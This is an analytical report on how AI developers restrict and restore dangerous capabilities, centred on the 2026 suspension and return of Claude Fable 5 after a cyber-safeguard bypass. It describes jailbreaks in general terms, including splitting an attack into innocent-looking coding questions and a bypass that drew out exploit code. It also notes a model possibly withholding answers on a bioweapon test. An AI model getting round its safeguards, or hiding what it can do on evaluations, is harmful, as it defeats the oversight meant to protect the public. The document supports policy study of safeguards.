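# Deciding whether to restore a restricted capability in a powerful AI model

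## What does it mean to restrict a capability and to restore it?

A general-purpose AI model can do things that its developer does not want to offer to everyone. A model that can repair a company's software, for example, can also find flaws in that software and write code to break in through them. Developers therefore block some abilities, sometimes by choice and sometimes because a government orders it, and must later decide whether to allow them again. A *restriction* is any measure that stops some or all users from using a capability the model has. A *restoration* is a decision to loosen or remove that measure for some or all users.

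These restrictions aim to prevent *misuse*, which means people using a model to do harm, such as a criminal having it write code that locks up a hospital's records. Decisions about these restrictions are difficult because harmful requests often look like ordinary work. Many capabilities are *dual-use*, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and the request alone does not show which the user has in mind. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a biological example when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It had tested how well Mythos 5 could predict the effect of a genetic change on the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a type of virus that gene therapies use as a carrier. Models of this class beat specialised protein models at the task without explicit training for it. Anthropic warned that the same skill could help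 someone design dangerous viruses.

How much a restriction protects depends on *uplift*, which is how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success above what other available tools already give. A model provides almost no uplift if it points out a flaw that free scanning software also reports, but a lot if it joins several flaws into a working attack when no public tool could. Many developers use such judgements to set *capability thresholds* in their policies, levels of ability at which they must strengthen their protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and lists thresholds in nine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the successors to the June models, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches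 the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic places the new model between the two, with some uncertainty.

### Where the ability sits

A model's abilities are stored in its *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Most restrictions leave an ability in the weights and block access to it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model with two levels of *safeguards*, which are measures that keep a deployed model from giving harmful help, such as a filter that stops a request for a working exploit. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers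 with the cyber filters lifted. Anthropic writes that the 5.1 pair share "identical model weights", so the public and restricted versions differ only in their filters and in who may use them.

Restoring a capability of this kind takes no new research and may take very little time. Even while restricted, the capability is dangerous if someone gets past the safeguards or steals the weights, so eleven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison also cover the security of the weights.

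Changing a filter does not always restore a capability. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026. If a reduction like that changes the model's weights, the developer has to train the model again to restore the ability.

### The kinds of restriction, from narrow to total

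*Refusal training* is the only common safeguard that changes the model's weights. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, which affects its willingness to answer far more than its ability. Anthropic also has "helpful-only" versions of its models, without any safeguards, which outside evaluators sometimes test alongside the finished models. To restore a capability restricted this way, the developer trains the model to decline less, and can reverse that with another round of training. Each round produces a somewhat different model, so earlier test results no longer fully apply.

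A *classifier* is a smaller automated system that scans requests and answers and blocks those it assigns to a forbidden category. Anthropic combined its classifiers for Fable 5 with *fallback*, in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the arrangement is safe because Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The protection therefore depends on the gap in ability between the two models, and it shrinks if the developer later replaces Opus 4.8 with a stronger model.

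When a classifier restricts a capability, restoring it means moving the classifier's boundary. Anthropic did this in August 2026, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic did it again in September with Fable 5.1, allowing users to search for software vulnerabilities while still blocking the development of exploits for them. A developer can move the boundary back as soon as it has a replacement classifier, but it cannot retract the answers the model gave in the meantime. An exploit that an attacker obtained during that period works until someone fixes the vulnerability.

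Other restrictions apply to people instead of requests. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, a step the company described as temporary (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Restoring the capability then means admitting more people, often through *trusted access*, in which the developer offers a less restricted model to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. The developer can later close an account, but the customer keeps whatever the model has already produced.

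In a *delayed release*, the public gets no access until a set date or until a condition is met. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its first Mythos-class model to selected partners and made general release conditional on safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. Two months later, it judged that it had them. Governments can also delay a release. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that, according to O'Brien, lets US officials examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. Releasing the model restores the capability, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can still switch it off afterwards.

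A *suspension* switches off a model that people already use. Fable 5 was suspended between 12 June and 1 July 2026, after the US government imposed export controls on it. Suspension is the bluntest of these measures because it removes every harmless use along with the harmful ones. It is technically easy to lift and reimpose, but doing so disrupts customers who have built their work around the model.

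*Withholding the weights* does not fit neatly at the end of this scale, because people who use the model through the developer's website may not notice it. It is also the only restriction that a developer cannot reimpose after lifting it. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies, and the developer's classifiers, account checks and monitoring do not cover them. The developer can therefore reverse other kinds of restoration only while it keeps the weights private. Ding and Anderson note that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them on their own machines and change the settings. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights, although users had downloaded models in the series in very large numbers. Weights can also become public before the developer intends. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability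 AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked twelve days after the hosted release.

### How safeguards go wrong

A *false positive* is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, as when a patient asks Fable 5 to explain some laboratory results and gets the weaker model. A *false negative* is a harmful request that gets through, such as an attacker's request for an intrusion tool disguised as routine debugging. A stricter classifier produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and that it made this *safety margin* much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

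The company has not been entirely consistent about what it counts as a false positive. In June it described blocks inside the margin as false positives, but in its September system card it used the term only for blocked uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Under the narrower definition, a developer can report few false positives while still blocking a good deal of harmless work.

The number of false positives also depends on the *base rate*, which is how often an event occurs in a population. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests about software flaws comes from an attacker, and that a classifier blocks 99% of those requests and 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it will block 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one in a hundred blocked requests is harmful.

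Attackers also try to raise the safeguards' error rates. A *jailbreak* is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, for instance by splitting an attack on a power company into dozens of innocent-looking coding questions. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by their reach. A minor one gets only into the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a *universal jailbreak* works across a class of harmful requests. To find jailbreaks before attackers do, developers use *red-teaming*, authorised attempts to defeat the safeguards in order to measure and improve them. Before Fable 5 launched, outsiders seeking rewards tested it for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial.

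Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks. It aims to make them take so much time and effort to find that it can notice and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains with all safeguards in place. For example, a group might spend weeks finding a universal jailbreak, keep it secret, and use it to attack a water utility before monitoring detects it. Restoring a capability always leaves some of this risk, so whoever approves the restoration has to judge how much is acceptable.

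### How restoring differs from a first release

When a developer considers restoring a capability, it usually has a history of how the model was used, as well as the kinds of test results and forecasts it had before the first release. In June 2026, Anthropic decided to keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks and partly to find false positives. Such records are incomplete. In September, Anthropic allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until it can offer a system that stores the data under the customer's own control. While a restriction is in force, the records also show only what people asked for, not what they would have done with the answer. If there has been an incident, it provides more specific evidence, because engineers can reproduce the technique and check whether a new safeguard stops it.

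After a release, users can point to projects the restriction has interrupted and questions it has left unanswered. When Anthropic narrowed its biology filters in August, it cited ordinary uses such as understanding symptoms and learning biology. This evidence is real but one-sided. People can complain when a classifier blocks them, but nobody can point to an attack that did not happen, so pressure to restore the capability tends to build whether or not the danger has shrunk.

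The other difference is that someone has to say what has changed. If nothing has, either the restriction was a mistake or lifting it would be. The safeguards may have changed, or what attackers can get elsewhere; the developer may also understand the danger better or propose to admit only certain users. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said that a new classifier blocked the reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases but caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. It added that government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and thought highly of them. It also maintained that the technique had exposed nothing that weaker models couldn't do. The better classifier addresses the worry that led to the restriction, while the comparison with weaker models implies that the worry was too large to begin with.

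### Two early precedents

Developers faced the same choice with much weaker systems. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but released only its smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), citing the danger of misuse. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes the stages as a way to leave time for analysing risks and benefits as the models grew. The stages were conditional, at least on paper, because OpenAI wrote in August that findings from its research partners, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could still change the plan.

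In November OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing the full GPT-2 model. Readers had rated its text at 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Determined actors could also build such a model themselves, and by August OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that one independent researcher had announced that he would publish his copy.

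The evidence for the release was mixed. Extremism researchers had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's tool for recognising the model's text succeeded about 95% of the time, but the company had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better. The clean record on misuse came from the smaller versions, and OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. Its strongest argument was that others could replicate the model, because this bore directly on uplift. OpenAI could not reverse the release, because it had published the weights.

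The return of face editing to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E in 2022 was a restoration in the full sense, because OpenAI had earlier removed the feature for fear of misuse, as Creative Bloq pointed out at the time. That summer OpenAI had been rejecting uploaded pictures with realistic faces to reduce the risk of deceptive images. On 19 September it told users by email that they could upload and edit faces again. The email, reproduced in *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (Nono.MA, 2022), first describes what users had been missing. A reconstructive surgeon had used the tool to help patients picture the results of an operation, and filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them. The email then lists what had changed: filters that were better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content, fewer false alarms, and new techniques for detecting and responding to misuse.

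OpenAI gave no figures for any of these improvements, so users had to take them on trust. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports that users were creating more than two million images a day that month. At that rate, a type of abuse found in only one image in 10,000 would appear 200 times a day. The company's rules still forbade uploading pictures of people without their consent, but no filter can check for consent from the picture alone.

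## How was Claude Fable 5 suspended and restored?

OpenAI lifted its own restriction when it brought back face editing, but in June 2026 Anthropic had to persuade US officials before it could switch Claude Fable 5 back on, because the government had imposed the restriction. The public record of how it did so comes mostly from Anthropic's own posts and from reporters who saw the government's letters.

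### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. According to people close to the company, the government knew that the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source who said that Anthropic had notified officials several times and that they had not objected. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites one who claimed that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved it.

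Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Drawing on Washington Post reporting, Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe a quarrel over who could use Mythos, the version for selected partners. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

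Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, but the government learned of the finding when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers. Axios found that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

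The Amazon report is not public, as Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) notes in *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models*. Anthropic describes the technique as a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Security teams use such code, called a *proof of concept*, to confirm that a flaw is real, but an attacker can use it as a starting point for an attack.

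The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also cites a report that Amodei spent the calls arguing that the bypass was narrow. The accounts are compatible, because Amodei thought the finding too small to justify a recall and officials took that as a refusal to treat it seriously.

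At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces the letter's central passage. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to send the Fable or Mythos models to any other country or to give any foreign national access to them, wherever that person was. Violating the order could bring criminal and civil penalties.

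Lutnick used *export controls*, rules that require a licence to send sensitive goods or technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" standard, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, by about 10 p.m. According to Nolan, the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress and regulators had not designed these powers for systems that people use only over the internet.

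Reporters who read the letter disagreed about whether it gave a reason. Bloomberg found no reason in it beyond the laws that Lutnick cited, while Reuters reported his warning that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Lutnick seems to have named the general kind of harm those laws cover without describing the technical finding. Nolan also relays a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. Confirmed misuse would have made the case for a shutdown much stronger, but nobody has published evidence of any.

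### The return, in two steps

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by the weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build such safeguards, as Anthropic reiterated in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the night of the shutdown. If officials had held to this demand, Fable 5 could not have been restored.

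On 26 June Lutnick made a first concession by allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex to his letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them, including major companies and government agencies. The permission also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would end up in the wrong hands. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he kept the right to change the list at any time. He did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

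Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because officials could assess whether each of a hundred named institutions was likely to misuse the model or let others in. They could not do that with the general public, so Fable 5's return depended on its safeguards. The approval of Mythos 5 therefore provides almost no evidence about whether those safeguards work.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the export controls on both models. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes his post on X, which said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved US organisations while Anthropic continued to discuss access for its other partners, in the US and abroad, with the government. Officials therefore kept some influence over access after the legal order ended.

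### What the evidence for restoring it can bear

Axios observed that the 26 June letter did not make clear how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. Almost all of the public case for restoring Fable 5 comes from a post Anthropic published four days later.

As part of that case, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. It also reports that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, and it names eight of them, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker who can get a result from Kimi K2.7 gains nothing by tricking Fable 5 into producing it.

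The comparison has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer by giving her the report, though that does not make her wrong.

Anthropic has not published how often each model succeeded, how many attempts it had or how much guidance it needed. A model that "could" find a flaw might find it once in fifty attempts or every time. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports, citing a company source, that the vulnerabilities were already known and patched. Weaker models may have been trained on descriptions of known flaws, so they could look closer to Fable 5 on this test than they would on undiscovered flaws. The comparison also covers only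 what Amazon's researchers obtained, not what a more determined person might have obtained with the same technique.

On 12 June, Anthropic described the finding as a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It did not mention the exploit code, which it acknowledged on 30 June. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the code made no difference to the danger, but readers of the first statement would have had an incomplete picture of what worried officials.

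Anthropic's other main evidence was the new classifier's success rate of "over 99%" against Amazon's technique. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* puts the rate at 99.9%, but Anthropic's wording does not support that, and the difference is large for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance would be about 10%. Anthropic says that the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might notice someone who tried the same thing a hundred times.

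The percentage also describes one technique that Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to catch. A high score is therefore expected, and it is weak evidence that the classifier would catch a new variation. Anthropic has not published how many attempts it tested, whether it reworded them, or how many extra false alarms the classifier raises in routine coding and debugging.

Each of the two claims also weakens the other. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Someone who tries Amazon's technique on the restored Fable 5 might therefore get much the same answer from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards stop it. The new classifier would still be useful if the technique could have been extended to tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do, but then the comparison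 with weaker models leaves out the dangerous tasks.

The remaining evidence comes from tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". These tests could in principle be the strongest evidence in the case, since outsiders ran them and could look for bypasses other than Amazon's. But the public knows CAISI's conclusion only through Anthropic, which benefited from it. No one has published how many hours CAISI spent testing, what methods it used or how many times it got past the safeguards.

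The missing report does not suggest that CAISI disagreed. In June, Gizmodo reported, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports. On the day the export controls ended, Senator Ted Budd called on Cairncross and another White House official to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick's approval is also some evidence that CAISI did not disagree, since he would have been unlikely to approve Fable 5 if researchers in his own department had just found a serious weakness in it.

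If the old safeguards were already "extraordinarily strong", CAISI's tests give no reason for the suspension and do not show that the new classifier improved anything important. Without the unpublished figures, it is impossible to tell whether the order was a mistake, as Anthropic maintained from the start, or whether "extraordinarily strong" is too vague to separate a model that is safe to release from one that is not.

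### The conditions

Lutnick attached conditions to the return. According to his letter of 30 June, as reported by Thomas and colleagues, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them without waiting for a complaint. It had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report any malicious activity to it. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

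Anthropic said that, under the arrangement, it will give government partners early access to new models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its staff will work alongside the partners during testing. Anthropic will also notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can have them tested independently. It will give the government its threat reports before publishing them and set aside computing power for government research. It has also begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

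Most of these terms concern the future, which makes sense once everyone accepts that some jailbreaks will succeed. The government first demanded safeguards that could not fail, then accepted a promise to find and fix failures. That standard is more realistic, but the published terms set no deadline for reporting a jailbreak and no severity level at which the controls would return, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic is meeting its commitments.

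The arrangement also gives Anthropic mixed incentives. Every report of malicious activity could give the Commerce Department a reason to act again. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's article that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government. But hiding an incident would break the agreement, and officials might hear of it from someone else, as they did in June.

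### Was the suspension justified?

Many security researchers thought the government had punished ordinary defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories, quoted by SC Media, argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the bypass had only enabled the kind of code review that keeps software safe. Moussouris added that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. The new classifier's extra false alarms suggest it did, but without figures nobody outside Anthropic can say by how much.

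The obvious reply is that attackers review code too. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes the stronger argument that Anthropic had decided the version without these safeguards was too dangerous for the public, so if people can easily get past them, Fable 5 carries the same risk that led Anthropic to hold Mythos back. That argument is sound, but it depends on how far past the safeguards people can get. Anthropic graded Amazon's technique as reaching only the safety margin, and Moussouris' reading of the report fits that. The researchers have the better case on the behaviour that Amazon found.

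Anthropic had made such an incident more likely by setting such a wide margin. The more harmless work a classifier blocks, the easier it is for someone to get a harmless answer that it was meant to block, which still looks like a broken safeguard. If a government reacted to every bypass in the same way, developers would have a reason to narrow their margins so that fewer harmless answers count as failures.

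Critics also asked why the government had left rival models alone if they could do the same things. An administration official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the government first. The official was comparing what the models could do without safeguards, while Anthropic was comparing what the bypass had brought out, so both could be right. The official's standard does not explain the timing, because officials had known about Mythos' abilities since April and, on Anthropic's account, had not objected to the launch. Their confidence in the safeguards did change between 9 and 12 June, and the content of the Amazon report matters a great deal in explaining why.

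The best argument for the suspension is the risk of more serious jailbreaks. CyberScoop reports that the Amazon findings convinced officials that such jailbreaks were about to follow and would open up Mythos' full cyber abilities. Their concern was plausible. According to SC Media, the UK's AI Security Institute had made partial progress toward such a jailbreak in about two days of testing before launch, although it never completed a long attack and warned against treating its interim results as a measure of the safeguards' strength.

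Anthropic answered that if every developer had to recall a model over a narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would halt. This is a good objection to requiring perfect safeguards, but it is weaker against a government that tolerates imperfect safeguards on ordinary models and asks for more from the most capable ones.

The public evidence for restoring Fable 5 addresses this fear least. The evidence about weaker models and the new classifier concerns Amazon's technique, and only CAISI's unpublished tests could reveal much about others. On 30 June Anthropic reported that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak. But the public had had access to Fable 5 for less than four days before the shutdown, so outside attackers had had very little time to look for one.

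### GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 was partially restored, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of government-approved customers at the administration's request. It released the model to the public on 9 July. The request to OpenAI weakens the suspicion that the administration was only retaliating against Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military uses of its models. (Sacks had denied any connection.) It also fits the official's claim that other models at Mythos' level would have to go through the government.

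In Fable 5's case, officials responded to a particular bypass, whereas Gold says OpenAI received its request because of GPT-5.6 Sol's advanced capabilities. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Officials were still working out how the voluntary review under the executive order of 2 June would operate, according to the Associated Press (2026). CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the Fable 5 affair showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", a criticism that also applies to GPT-5.6 Sol.

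Delaying a model's release is much less disruptive than recalling it. Nobody had yet built their work around GPT-5.6 Sol, and officials could examine it before most attackers could reach it. But a delay based on general ability is harder to justify ending. Anthropic could say that it now blocked a particular technique. A model does not become less capable in 13 days unless its developer changes it, so the public release must have become acceptable because safeguards improved, new test results came in, or officials became more willing to accept the risk.

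## What must be shown before a restriction is lifted, and to whom?

Anthropic defended the return of Fable 5 by arguing that its new classifier stopped the reported technique and that weaker models could do the same work anyway. These claims are independent, because the first concerns Anthropic's safeguards and the second concerns what attackers already have. Anyone judging such evidence must first decide what it is supposed to prove.

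### Four standards of proof

The strictest standard requires a developer to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability. In tests without safeguards, even skilled people with good tools must be unable to get the model to do the harmful task. Jailbreaks then matter little, since the model could not do the task even if an attacker got past its safeguards. But the model may fail a test only because the testers prompted it badly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

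The result can also depend on how testers count refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on practical obstacles to making a biological weapon, with a warning level of 80%. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. The lower score suggests that Astra lacks the knowledge, but it may only have been withholding it. OpenAI relied on the higher score, which is safer because someone with a jailbreak might get the withheld answers, though it probably overstates what Astra knows.

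A developer can instead concede that the model is dangerous and argue that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. It then has to show how an attacker might get past the safeguards, how often they would stop such an attempt, and how much risk is acceptable. Developers publish a good deal about their safeguards but very little about how much risk they would accept.

Another possible standard is that the capability adds little to what attackers can already get. Unlike with the other standards, the answer can change while the model and its safeguards stay the same. For example, if a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model, a useful restriction may no longer protect anyone.

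The remaining standard is that the benefits of restoring the capability outweigh the risks. It is the only standard that includes the harm caused by the restriction, such as flaws that defenders fail to find. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to compare frequent, modest benefits with a rare disaster.

The standards can diverge widely in a single case. Suppose a developer has blocked its model from all work on the software that runs water-treatment plants, and now wants to allow that work again with a classifier that blocks only exploits that work. Without safeguards, the model can write an exploit for 12 of 40 recently published flaws. A freely downloadable model can do so for 10 of the same 40. With the classifier on, hired testers get an exploit in 2 of 200 attempts.

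The model has the capability, so the proposal fails the strictest standard. It does well when judged by what attackers would gain, because the free model is almost as good, unless the two extra flaws are in the most widely used pump controller. Whether the safeguards are good enough depends on the attack success rate the developer must choose to tolerate. The classifier passes if the limit is one success in 50 attempts but fails if it is one in 1,000.

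Weighing benefits against risks gives an even less stable answer. Suppose water companies would use the model to prevent three attacks a year, criminals would use it to carry out one more, and each attack costs $20 million. Restoring the capability would then save $40 million a year. But a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a poisoning that costs $100 billion would add $100 million to the expected annual loss, which outweighs the saving. None of the tests measures whether one in 1,000 is the right figure.

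Disagreements like these are easier to resolve when the developer writes out its reasoning. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each premise, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For the water software, the main claim might be that the restored model will not cause a serious attack on a plant. The supporting premises would cover who might try, how often the classifier stops them and how quickly the developer would notice a successful attempt. A reviewer could then accept the test results but reject the tolerance of one in 50.

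*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three arguments that AI safety cases typically use: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls prevent harm even if the model has that ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The third argument offers little assurance against misuse, because the user supplies the bad intention.

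A safety case must also go to someone with the power to reject it. Britain has required offshore oil and gas operators to submit safety cases to a regulator since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. An AI developer that writes a safety case only for its own managers still reasons more clearly, but it loses most of the protection of an outside check.

### What developers have promised

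OpenAI first assesses what a model can do. Its framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit *zero-days*, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

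The framework generally requires no special safeguards for models below High. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. Staff give it a report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. The safeguards report has to explain how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and what risk remains. On misuse, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, or that the people with access will not misuse the model. The group may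 consult outside experts but does not have to. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

OpenAI does not define how much risk can remain for it to count as "sufficiently" minimised. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch complained that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The problem is common across the industry. In a study for the risk-management organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. These scores measure written commitments, so a company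 may do better in practice, but outsiders cannot hold it to a limit it has not written down.

OpenAI has more specific rules about competitors. It measures a model's biological uplift against the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots existed, so a competitor's release cannot move a model below the High threshold. But its Safety Advisory Group does consider the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

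These conditions are better than an unlimited right to match competitors, but they still allow small risks to add up. Once one company has released a poorly protected model, each further company that relaxes its safeguards may add only a little risk. If ten companies in turn each judge their own contribution too small to matter, the total may still be large. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry in this way.

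Competitors play a different role in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2, which METR included in its comparison, required Anthropic to apply safeguards that reduced risk to an acceptable level once a capability threshold was reached. Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3 in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But a competitor's progress is weak evidence that a capability is safe to release, because attackers cannot use the competitor's model if it is unreleased or well protected.

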